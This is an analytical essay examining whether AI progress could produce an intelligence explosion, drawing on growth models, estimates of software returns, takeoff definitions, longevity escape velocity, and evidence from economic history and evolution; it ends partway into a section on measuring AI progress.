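The British statistician I. J. Good applied the idea of self-feeding growth to machines in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

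Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably", as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Each machine could design a better successor and the total improvement could still be small. If the first improvement were 10 per cent, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on for ever, no machine would be more than a little over a fifth better than the first. Good showed that a feedback loop could exist, but his conclusion also requires the loop to be strong.

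In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a feedback loop that would be strong enough, as Ord recounts. Computer chips had been doubling in speed about every two years. Suppose AI programs running on those chips took over the work of designing them. After the first two-year doubling, the programs would think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year and the one after that six months. Chip speed would reach infinity after four years, which is the b = 1 curve again. This model ignores the fact that chips get harder to improve.

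### The returns parameter

Economists who model the process today include that difficulty. They usually hold hardware fixed, since new chip factories take years to build, and ask what improvements in software could do alone. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a fixed stock of computers can do. The returns parameter, r, is the number of times A doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles.

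Suppose AI systems do all of this research on a fixed stock of hardware. When A doubles, the same computers do twice as much research a month. But the easy ideas have gone, and the next doubling of A needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. Dividing the extra work by the extra workforce gives the length of each doubling as a multiple of the one before:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

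If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 79 per cent as long as the last, and progress speeds up. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 135 per cent as long as the last, and progress slows even though the machines doing the work keep getting more efficient. In the notation of the growth curves, b equals 1 − 1/r, so growth is hyperbolic exactly when r is above one.

If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take a little over four years when r is 1.5, ten years when r is exactly 1, and about 53 years when r is 0.7.

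Progress could still jump suddenly if the value is below one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI matches human experts at roughly today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands, so switching to AI could cause a break in the rate of progress without an intelligence explosion, because the burst would later die away.

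### What r might be

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast research on it has grown. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year and research staff at leading laboratories by a factor of about 2.4. The ratio of the logarithms of these two factors is 1.07.

Tadepalli also collected earlier estimates. Erdil and colleagues had used computer chess in 2024. In 2025 Ho and Whitfill studied language models and computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. The other two come from Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, and from Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

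| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none | 1–4 |

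Most of the central estimates are above one, but most of the ranges include values both above and below one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, similarly concluded from the earlier evidence that hyperbolic growth in software was plausible enough to prepare for, though not established.

Chan and colleagues worked out what the higher estimates would mean. Their version of the model defines the returns parameter, r, as λ divided by β, where λ measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's central results across three subfields and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half,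 so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

This estimate of λ may be too high. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped each other more than they got in each other's way. Ord and Tadepalli follow the economist Charles Jones in capping λ at one, because people who work in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. The simpler formula, with its 79 per cent, sets λ at exactly one. Lowering λ to one while keeping r the same lengthens the year and a half to about 23 months. Progress still accelerates, but how quickly depends on λ, and the data give only a rough estimate of it.

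Chan and colleagues list other reasons to distrust the estimates. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period studied, so some gains credited to better software may have come from more powerful hardware, which would make r look too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r look too low. Ho and Whitfill estimated the number of researchers by counting the people who published papers, which could cause errors in either direction. Whatever r is now, it must eventually drop below one, because software will reach physical limits.

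### Bottlenecks

A more basic objection to the calculation is that AI research needs not only researchers but also a great deal of computing power to test their ideas. A million automated researchers with only enough computers for a thousand may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this through the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. If σ is above one, enough planning can replace experiments, and an explosion is at least possible. If σ is below one, the fixed stock of computers caps useful research, however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could have started it on their own. In the industries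 that economists have studied, from farming to semiconductors, discoveries have instead become harder to make.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software has in the past reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the same computers can run more of them. But this gain cancels out if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, since better software lets a laboratory train a larger model, which then needs larger experiments. Chan and colleagues think the limited data would rule out an explosion in that case. However, researchers can already predict quite a lot about large models from very small ones, and they might get better at it. Nobody yet has the data to decide between these possibilities.

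Tasks that machines cannot do are another obstacle. In the standard model, enough first-year computing students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of work AI does per unit of computing on tasks it can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, machines finish their own tasks faster, but research is still held up by the tasks left to humans. Improving capability alone spreads the same computers over more tasks, so each task gets less machine labour. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one cannot make up for too little in the other.

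In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over the last human task, but an explosion can still happen provided the share of human-only tasks shrinks quickly enough. Tadepalli calculates a separate returns figure for capability, which must exceed one, as must the figure for efficiency. The capability figure is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. The efficiency figure is only 1.07, so efficiency is the likelier obstacle. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulated combinations of plausible values, though Tadepalli warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

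Cunningham and colleagues think AI is very likely to help with some parts of model-building more than others, and that this would produce temporary "growth spurts". Suppose the cost of building a model has two equal parts and AI can reduce only one of them. Making that part a thousand times cheaper roughly halves the total cost, and reducing it further saves almost nothing. An observer during the spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

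They also roughly estimate how strong the loop is now. By their reckoning, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. The figure has been about 9 per cent since AI coding agents arrived, and it seems to be rising. Even if it reaches 15 per cent, the acceleration may be limited to narrow abilities, such as optimising code, where a machine can check its own answers. Software could then improve explosively while most of the economy carried on much as before.

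The last bottleneck is time. The growth equations treat feedback as continuous, so each improvement helps with the next one instantly. In practice, a laboratory has to train a new model before that model can help, and a large training run can take three months or more. Ord calls the time each cycle of feedback takes the generation time, and proves that a curve can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Solomonoff's chips meet that condition because each generation takes half as long as the last. If the generation time has a minimum, even an hour, the curve can't reach infinity at a finite date, however large the improvement per generation.

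Ord considers arbitrarily short generations very unlikely and finds a different sequence plausible. Progress starts at the pace of human research. As machines take over the research, the growth rate rises for a while, then settles at a new and much faster exponential. Finally, the curve flattens as it approaches some limit. The rate of progress breaks from its past, possibly by a huge amount, but the curve never becomes vertical.

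### Slow and fast takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people who argue about whether it would be slow or fast do not always mean the same thing by those words. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives two definitions. Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last, with a slow one taking decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead, defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

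Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still very quick. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes 23 years to double, while one that doubles in four years is growing at 19 per cent. Even the hyperbolic curve with b = 1 counts as slow by his definition. Starting from 3 per cent growth, output on that curve would double between about year 25 and year 29, before the first one-year doubling begins in year 31. The equation reaches infinity two years later. Any hyperbolic curve with b no higher than 2 also meets the definition, so predicting a slow takeoff in this sense does not rule out an explosion.

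Bostrom's definition is harder to apply because it requires knowing how far superintelligence is from human-level AI. If the gap were ten doublings of software efficiency, the earlier example with r at 1.5 would be a moderate takeoff of about four years, and the one with r at 0.7 would be a slow takeoff of half a century. The actual number is unknown. More efficient software might not lead to superintelligence at all, since it gives a laboratory more workers of the same ability. Ord suggests that these models really describe a labour explosion.

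The same takeoff can also be classified differently under the two definitions. A laboratory might privately go from human-level AI to superintelligence in a few months, and businesses might then take ten years to make much use of it. That takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's measure and could be slow by Christiano's. Believers in a gradual takeoff doubt that AI's capabilities would get so far ahead of its use. They expect AI to speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with each stage reaching the market and giving people some warning. Believers in a rapid takeoff think the later stages could follow each other too quickly for that. Davidson and Houlden guess that a software explosion would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, but only about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years into that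 time.

### Escape velocity for a human life

Life extension also has a threshold, though the mathematics is different. Aubrey de Grey, a British researcher on ageing, described it in *Escape Velocity* (2004). At the ages when most people die, the yearly risk of death rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age. If a woman of 67 has a 1.5 per cent risk of dying this year, her risk will be 1.65 per cent at 68, about 3.9 per cent at 77, and about 10 per cent at 87.

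Now suppose that medicine lowers the death rate at every age by 10 per cent a year. Ageing a year would raise the woman's risk of death from 1.5 to 1.65 per cent, but by then the rate for 68-year-olds has fallen by a tenth, so her risk is 1.485 per cent. As long as medicine keeps improving at this pace, her risk stays about level as she ages. De Grey calls this pace actuarial escape velocity. He compares ageing to falling off a cliff, with medicine as a jet pack that can slow the fall or, with enough thrust, reverse it.

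If death rates stay at today's levels, the woman can expect to live about another 17 years. A steady fall of 2 per cent a year raises that to about 20 years, 5 per cent to 26, and 8 per cent to 43, so each extra percentage point adds more years than the one before. At 9.1 per cent, the fall exactly cancels the effect of ageing, and she can expect another 67 years however old she gets. If death rates fall faster than that, her risk of dying declines as she ages.

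This can happen without a jump in any growth rate. Death rates that fall by 10 per cent a year, for example, are shrinking exponentially. The steady trend produces a sudden change in consequences, as it did for the tenant whose rent rose every January.

De Grey concluded that the first person to reach 1,000 is probably only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150. The reasoning is that the fall in death rates keeps each person's annual risk of dying near its level when the fall began. For a man of 90, that may be around 15 per cent. Most people in his position die within a few years, and perhaps a handful out of millions reach 150. People a little younger never become so frail, so their risk each year is lower than his. Over centuries that advantage compounds, and a few of them reach 1,000.

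The claim requires death rates to fall by 10 per cent a year at all ages and to keep falling indefinitely, and it is extremely sensitive to both conditions. If death rates fall by the full 10 per cent, the 67-year-old woman's risk of dying falls by 1 per cent a year, and her chance of living to 1,000 is about 22 per cent. A fall that exactly cancels ageing is less than one percentage point smaller, but it reduces her chance to less than one in a million. If the improvement stopped after 50 years, she would be 117, with the body and prospects of a woman in her sixties, and would begin to age normally.

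In *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future* (2007), de Grey explained how medicine might keep up such a pace. He thinks of ageing as damage that builds up in cells and tissues, some of it easy to repair and some difficult. A first treatment makes 60-year-olds biologically 40 by repairing the easy damage. At 80 they are biologically 60 again, but more of their damage is now difficult to repair, so the same treatment might gain them only ten years. They need a better one, and researchers have had 20 years to develop it. A mouse given the equivalent treatment would need its next one after only about two years, which is too short a time for medicine to improve. De Grey therefore thinks escape velocity is plausible for people but implausible for mice.

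This loop is weaker than the one in AI research, because a more efficient AI system can do more research itself, while a rejuvenated 80-year-old mostly depends on other people to do it. De Grey therefore needs a separate reason to expect steady progress, and he uses the history of aviation. People failed to fly for centuries, but after the Wright brothers the improvements came smoothly: Lindbergh's Atlantic crossing after 24 years, the first jet airliner 22 years later, and Concorde 20 years after that. But airlines had retired Concorde in 2003, and passengers today fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. A technology can improve smoothly for decades and then stop, and a patient who depends on the next improvement may not survive if it does.

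### What the equations leave open

All these models calculate an outcome from an assumed number, which has to come from outside the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". The equations cannot show that r is above one, that b is above zero or that death rates will fall by 10 per cent a year.

Ord shows that no finite stretch of data, however long, can settle whether a process will eventually explode, meaning reach infinity at a finite date, because the answer depends on what happens further up the curve. Suppose an AI system's score grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. That is faster than any exponential and looks like a hyperbola, but if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the score never reaches infinity at any date. A hyperbola fitted to data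 from past centuries has the same limitation.

Whether progress looks steady or accelerating also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which is used to rate players. But the scale is logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. People need to agree on how to measure intelligence before they can ask whether the rate of progress in AI has changed abruptly, and they have not yet agreed.

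Death rates are easy to define, but de Grey's figure is still an assumption. The medical progress he asks for in 2007 sounds much slower, since researchers would at first have to halve the amount of irreparable damage about every 40 years. Whether that would cut death rates by 10 per cent a year depends on how damage leads to death, which nobody can measure at an age such as 200 because nobody has lived that long.

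## Evidence from evolution and economic history

The growth equations require outside data, and history provides the longest record. Many proponents of the continuity view claim that progress has followed a single trajectory from the first living cells, through stone tools and steam engines, to NBIC. If they are right, some measure of progress should follow one curve over that whole span. If the record instead divides into periods with different rates of progress, then a radical break would have precedents.

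### Progress counted in generations

In the 2002 report, Roco and Bainbridge listed what they considered very significant augmentations to human performance, with dates in generations before the present. The earliest entry, the development of cells, bodies and brains, is dated only "m". Most of the later entries appear below, with generations converted to years at 25 years per generation.

| Generation | Augmentation | Years before 2002 |
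|---|---|---|
| −100,000 | *Homo erectus*, speech | 2.5 million |
| −10,000 | *Homo sapiens*, making tools | 250,000 |
| −500 | Creating art | 12,500 |
| −400 | Agriculture, writing, libraries | 10,000 |
| −40 | Universities | 1,000 |
| −24 | Printing | 600 |
| −16 | Renaissance in science, accurate clocks | 400 |
| −10 | Industrial Revolution | 250 |
| −5 | Telephone | 125 |
| −4 | Radio | 100 |
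| −3 | Television | 75 |
| −2 | Computers | 50 |
| −1 | Microbiology, Internet | 25 |

They then extended the list into the future. They expected converging technologies to yield, within one generation, products that improve physical and mental performance, and they listed "Evolution transcending human cell, body, and brain?" for some distant generation n.

James Spohrer, a computer scientist who contributed to the 2002 report, and Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, gave the reasoning behind such a list in *Converging Technologies for Enhancing Human Performance* (2003). They treated longer lives, higher incomes and wider Internet use as the latest part of a progression about two million years old. They argued that human bodies and brains had evolved together with language and tools over that time, each making the other more capable.

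However, their own account includes a large change of pace. They quoted the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who estimated that languages evolve thousands of times faster than brains. They also divided human evolution into a stage in which people adapted to nature and a later one in which people adapt to information-filled surroundings they made themselves. Both stages can be described as part of one continuous process, but the mechanism and speed are different in each.

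### Kurzweil's law

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil developed the same idea into what he calls the law of accelerating returns. As Fisher and Severini explain, Kurzweil accepts that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, in an S-shaped curve. But he argues that the next technology builds on the last and improves faster, so the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. In his account, the process began shortly after the Big Bang with the first chemical structures, continued through life, brains and human technology, and will lead to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s.

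The law is hard to test because almost any plateau can count as the top of one S-curve before the next begins. Fisher and Severini also describe how Kurzweil's law grew from an observation about computer hardware into a claim about the purpose of the universe. Critics have called that claim religion. It appeals to cosmic destiny instead of giving a reason why the trend should continue.

Kurzweil's best-known evidence is a chart of milestones. For each milestone, he plotted how long ago it happened against the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the time by ten. The points fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present, which means the gaps between milestones keep shrinking in proportion to their age.

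### Why milestones crowd towards the present

Part of that line results from the choice of axes. If a milestone happened 100 years ago and the list stops today, the next milestone on the list must have come within 100 years, so recent gaps have to be short. The rest could come from compilers remembering recent events more readily. If a compiler thinks of about the same number of events from the last 100 years, the 900 years before that, and the 9,000 years before those, the chart will show a straight line even if change never accelerated.

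Kurzweil anticipated the charge that he had picked convenient events, and used fifteen lists by different people and institutions. This addresses possible bias on his part, but all fifteen compilers lived at about the same time and could share a bias toward recent events. Theodore Modis, the physicist who had assembled much of the collection, fitted an S-curve to milestones of this kind and concluded that the pace of change was near its peak.

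Roco and Bainbridge's table shows the effect. They put agriculture, writing and libraries in one row, although writing appeared about 5,000 years, or some 200 generations, after farming. They gave the telephone, radio and television a row each. If they had divided the recent past as coarsely as the Neolithic, everything from the first universities to the Internet would be in a single row, and most of the acceleration would disappear.

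The table also has nothing between the agriculture row and the universities, a gap of 9,000 years. Spohrer and Engelbart's own paper could help fill it, since they quote a passage crediting the first cities, around 3500 BC, with a burst of inventions that included the plough, the potter's wheel, the sailing boat, copper metallurgy and the calendar. Art is also misplaced, since people were painting caves more than 40,000 years ago. Moving it would break up one of the long early gaps.

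People in other centuries drew up different lists. In 1620 Francis Bacon named printing, gunpowder and the compass as the inventions that had changed the world, and of these only printing appears in the 2002 table. In 1947 the French writer François Meyer derived a law of evolutionary acceleration from just four upswings in human history, which he dated to 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. The intervals do shrink, but they depend on the dates Meyer chose.

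None of this shows that progress has been steady. There are far more people now than in the Stone Age, so some of the crowding must be real. To find out how much, researchers need a quantity they can estimate in the same way for every period.

### One curve through 12,000 years

The usual measure of long-run growth is gross world product, the value of everything people produce in a year. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so economists estimate early output by multiplying the population by a subsistence income. For 10,000 BC, 4 million people at $400 each gives $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. The population figures come from scattered censuses, archaeology and judgement. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose figures many researchers use, acknowledged that they occasionally guessed.

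In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, though they probably chose the exact day as a joke. The curve soon stopped fitting, because the population growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half.

The economist David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted one curve to estimates of economic output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He added random shocks to the growth equation, so that a plague or a lucky invention in one century affects all later ones. He estimated the strength of the feedback from the economy's size to its growth rate at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. This is well above zero, so on these data the growth rate has clearly risen with the size of the economy.

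Roodman described the results in plainer terms for his employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories, each starting from the real figure for 10,000 BC. Some simulated economies took off thousands of years before the real one, and others had still not taken off by AD 5000. When Roodman started the simulations from 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years. He did not treat this as a forecast, but concluded that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and might explode or collapse.

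Roodman then tested whether the Industrial Revolution was a break from the curve or only a fluctuation around it. He fitted the equation to the data up to 1700 and simulated the years to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated results. He repeated the test for later dates, adding the newer data each time, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. If the single curve were right, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Three high ones in a row suggest that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past. The four percentiles since 1990 are all low. The best single curve therefore fits the whole period well but does not capture the Industrial Revolution, the event that matters most to the dispute.

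Recent growth is evidence against constant acceleration. According to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, income per person in the most advanced economies has risen by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. The telephone came a little earlier, but radio, television, computers and the Internet all spread in that period. The period with the most entries in the 2002 table is therefore one in which the measured growth rate per person hardly changed. However, output statistics undercount new kinds of goods, so they may miss some acceleration.

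Roodman finds the steady growth more puzzling than the earlier acceleration. In standard theory, growth should speed up because larger economies contain more people who can have ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. The same models usually produce constant growth only when economists assume it.

### Several modes with breaks between them

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, fitted several curves rather than one to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long. He assumed that the economy grows at a constant rate for a long time, until some faster-growing activity within it becomes large enough to determine the overall growth rate.

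Hanson's preferred version of the model has three such modes. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth under farming and industry was in each case more than a hundred times faster than in the mode before. The switch to farming was sharp, probably because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while the switch to industry has been gradual. For comparison, Hanson estimated that the brain size of the largest-brained animals had doubled about every 34 million years since animals became common.

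Hanson's other version, a sum of four exponentials, had an average error of 1.8 per cent, while the best hyperbola had an error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. A closer fit was to be expected, because a sum of four exponentials has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has at most three. The hunting mode is also based on few data points. Hanson rejected the older population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC in favour of two newer ones, so a line through three points covers nearly all of the two million years.

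In the preferred version, industry overtakes the old economy around 2020, when output should be doubling about every 12 or 13 years. World output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, so the industrial mode, at least with a 6.3-year doubling time, had not arrived by the predicted date.

Hanson also estimated that if a new mode sped up growth as much as the earlier ones did, the economy would double every week or two. In a later version, he put the doubling time in days. He rightly called this a weak suggestion, since it generalises from two or three transitions. Yet it shows that a history of separate modes does not imply a less dramatic future. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, raises the same possibility in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*.

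In Hanson's model, the shift from hunting to farming was a break that raised the growth rate more than two-hundredfold, yet no farmer could have noticed it. The farming economy doubled every 909 years, which means it grew by less than 0.1 per cent a year. Some historians also apply the word "revolution" to changes over such long periods. *Technological Dimension of Big History and the Cybernetic Revolution* describes an agrarian revolution that started 12,000 years ago, with hoes, and ended 3,500 years ago, with ploughs and irrigation. The industrial revolution and then a third, "cybernetic" one followed. *The Cybernetic Revolution*, Harper's review of a book on the subject, lists the components of this third revolution as medicine, additive technologies, nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics, information technology and cognition, which is NBIC with three additions.

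### Whether the data can decide

In 2020 Ben Garfinkel argued that the early figures are too poor to show a smooth acceleration. In the discussion of his paper, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he reported a test on world population up to 1700, which put the strength of the feedback between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so the data from before the Industrial Revolution are compatible with plain exponential growth. He added that even this result means little if the population figures are guesses. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 per cent.

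Paul Christiano, whose definition of takeoff appeared earlier, answered with simpler arithmetic. Suppose output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown about 13,000-fold in the 10,000 years before that. Nobody believes this, so growth must have sped up at some point. But he conceded that this argument depends heavily on the estimate of growth after AD 1. If output only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold, which is far more plausible. An error of about a factor of two in one ancient estimate can therefore remove much of the evidence for acceleration.

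Garfinkel leaned towards separate eras for reasons other than the output series. Foragers who keep moving cannot accumulate draught animals and cleared fields as farmers can. Farming economies ran on plants, muscle and wind, and hardly anyone in them did organised research. He also cited counts of radiocarbon-dated remains, a rough guide to past population, which show distinct surges in several regions as intensive agriculture began. Christiano asked whether archaeologists had used the surge itself to date the start of intensive agriculture, and Garfinkel said he did not know.

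Christiano's other objection was that a long list of causes makes a break less likely, because causes that change at different times produce a gradual result. Garfinkel replied that these causes changed within the same few centuries and triggered one another. In Robert Allen's history of the Industrial Revolution, for instance, trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Garfinkel's answer seems fair for England around 1800, but it doesn't show how often such chains of causes occur.

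A sudden change does not even require a new cause. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) explains the Industrial Revolution with a process that had never changed. In the model, people make new goods by combining or modifying old ones. Ten goods can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so even if nearly all the combinations are useless, a very long period with few inventions ends in a sudden surge. On this account, the pace of invention broke with the past during the Industrial Revolution, although the mechanism stayed the same.

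Participants in this debate disagree more about the past than about the future. Roodman thinks growth may well have sped up in episodes, all of which may be over. Christiano concludes from history only that another acceleration may or may not come soon, but he still considers this an important correction to the assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. Bostrom made a related argument in *The Future of Humanity* to people who expect no fundamental change. He calculated in 2009 that the world would be almost fifty times richer by 2100 if the growth of the previous half-century continued, so a future in which the human condition stayed the same would itself be a radical break with long-established trends.

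### Sudden jumps in single technologies

World output combines the effects of thousands of inventions, which can hide jumps in individual technologies. The research group AI Impacts searched for such jumps and published its results in 2020. For each measure, such as the height of the tallest building, the group established the earlier trend and calculated how many years of progress at that rate a single advance represented. It counted an advance worth at least ten years as a discontinuity. It found ten events that were clearly worth more than a hundred years on some measure, and another 53 that were smaller or less certain.

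The ten include the Pyramid of Djoser, the George Washington Bridge, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were a break in rate, kind and consequences. Per kilogram, they released thousands of times as much energy as conventional explosives, by a process that no earlier weapon had used, and they changed how states fight and threaten each other. The George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931, nearly doubled the world record for bridge span, but it was still a suspension bridge and changed little outside New York and New Jersey.

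Penicillin was a new kind of drug, yet AI Impacts found no discontinuity in American syphilis deaths equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. By contrast, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, made in a modified wartime bomber in 1919, cut the fastest crossing from days to about 16 hours. Aircraft range had been growing gradually, and the jump came when it first exceeded the width of the ocean.

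The count shows that technology does not always improve smoothly, and that a famous invention need not have caused a jump in anything people measured. It cannot be used to estimate how often jumps occur, because the researchers mostly examined cases that somebody had already suggested as likely jumps.

### Breaks within evolution

Biologists also have a theory of breaks. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry identified eight changes in how living things store and pass on information. They include the joining of separate genes into chromosomes, the appearance of complex cells, the move from single cells to animals and plants, and the step from primate groups to human societies with language. After many of these transitions, things that had reproduced independently could reproduce only as parts of a larger whole.

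Complex cells are the clearest example. About two billion years ago, a microbe took in a bacterium that went on living inside it. Their descendants became dependent on each other. The bacterium's descendants lost most of their genes, many of them to the host, and became mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Natural selection then acted mainly on the combined cell rather than on two separate organisms. As far as anyone knows, this partnership succeeded only once, and every animal, plant and fungus descends from it.

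Mutation and selection continued throughout this history, and each intermediate form had parents much like itself. Yet the result was a new kind of individual, with possibilities that bacteria had not reached in well over a billion years. NBIC could therefore extend evolution and still be a break in kind. Ruling out a break requires showing that NBIC would resemble the long stretches between transitions, and calling it "evolution" does not show that. Deliberate design, discussed earlier, would be a further difference.

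Some biologists have asked whether people and AI could form the next such individual. Michael Gillings, Martin Hilbert and Darrell Kemp argued in 2016 that the merging of digital and biological information might amount to a major transition. In 2025 Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg considered whether humans and AI systems could become so dependent on each other that selection would act on the pair as a unit, as it does on a cell and its mitochondria.

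Even if people and AI systems came to depend on each other, selection could act on the pairs only if the pairs differed, children inherited something of their parents' pairing, and some pairings left more descendants than others. At present a company supplies much the same model to millions of customers and replaces it for all of them within a year or two, so children don't inherit their parents' chatbots. That could change if families passed on personal systems shaped by decades of shared life, but the theory would still describe only partnerships. It would not cover a superintelligence that could maintain and copy itself without people, which would be more like a bacterium that never came to live inside another cell.

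## Evidence from measurements of AI progress

Researchers have scored almost every important AI model since 2019, whereas ancient population figures are partly guesswork. On most of those scores, progress has been faster since early 2024. Progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has sped up again since October 2025, to roughly twice its previous rate. It is less clear whether the faster progress amounts to a jump, because the change appears at different dates on the three most widely used measures.

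### Prediction loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln(p). The loss is 0 if p was 100 per cent and 4.6 if p was 1 per cent. Developers average the loss over text the model was not trained on. They often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the average loss. An average loss of 2 gives a perplexity of 7.4, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

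In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss falls as a power of the computing power, C, that developers use in training:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, wherever on the curve the developer starts. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, pointed out that such laws hold over more than six orders of magnitude, and concluded in November 2025 that AI had shown no inflection point. But El Louadi produced the line in the chart by applying Kaplan's formula to the growth in computing power, so it would have been smooth whether or not AI had reached an inflection point.

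El Louadi also argued that returns were diminishing. Yearly gains on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose steeply. But by 2025 the best models were scoring around 90 per cent, so few points were left to gain.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its own models. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's description of the chart in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. It then starts falling with GPT-5.3, is much lower by GPT-6.2, and is lower still for an unreleased model. Taken alone, the chart would suggest a long plateau followed by a break in the rate of progress.

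The plateau is misleading because models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025. Most of the improvement came after the initial stage of training, which is the stage that loss measures, and especially once developers trained "reasoning models" to work through a problem in writing before answering. The recent drop is also uncertain. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on. Kaplan, now at Anthropic, published the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable.

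### How a smooth ability can look like a jump

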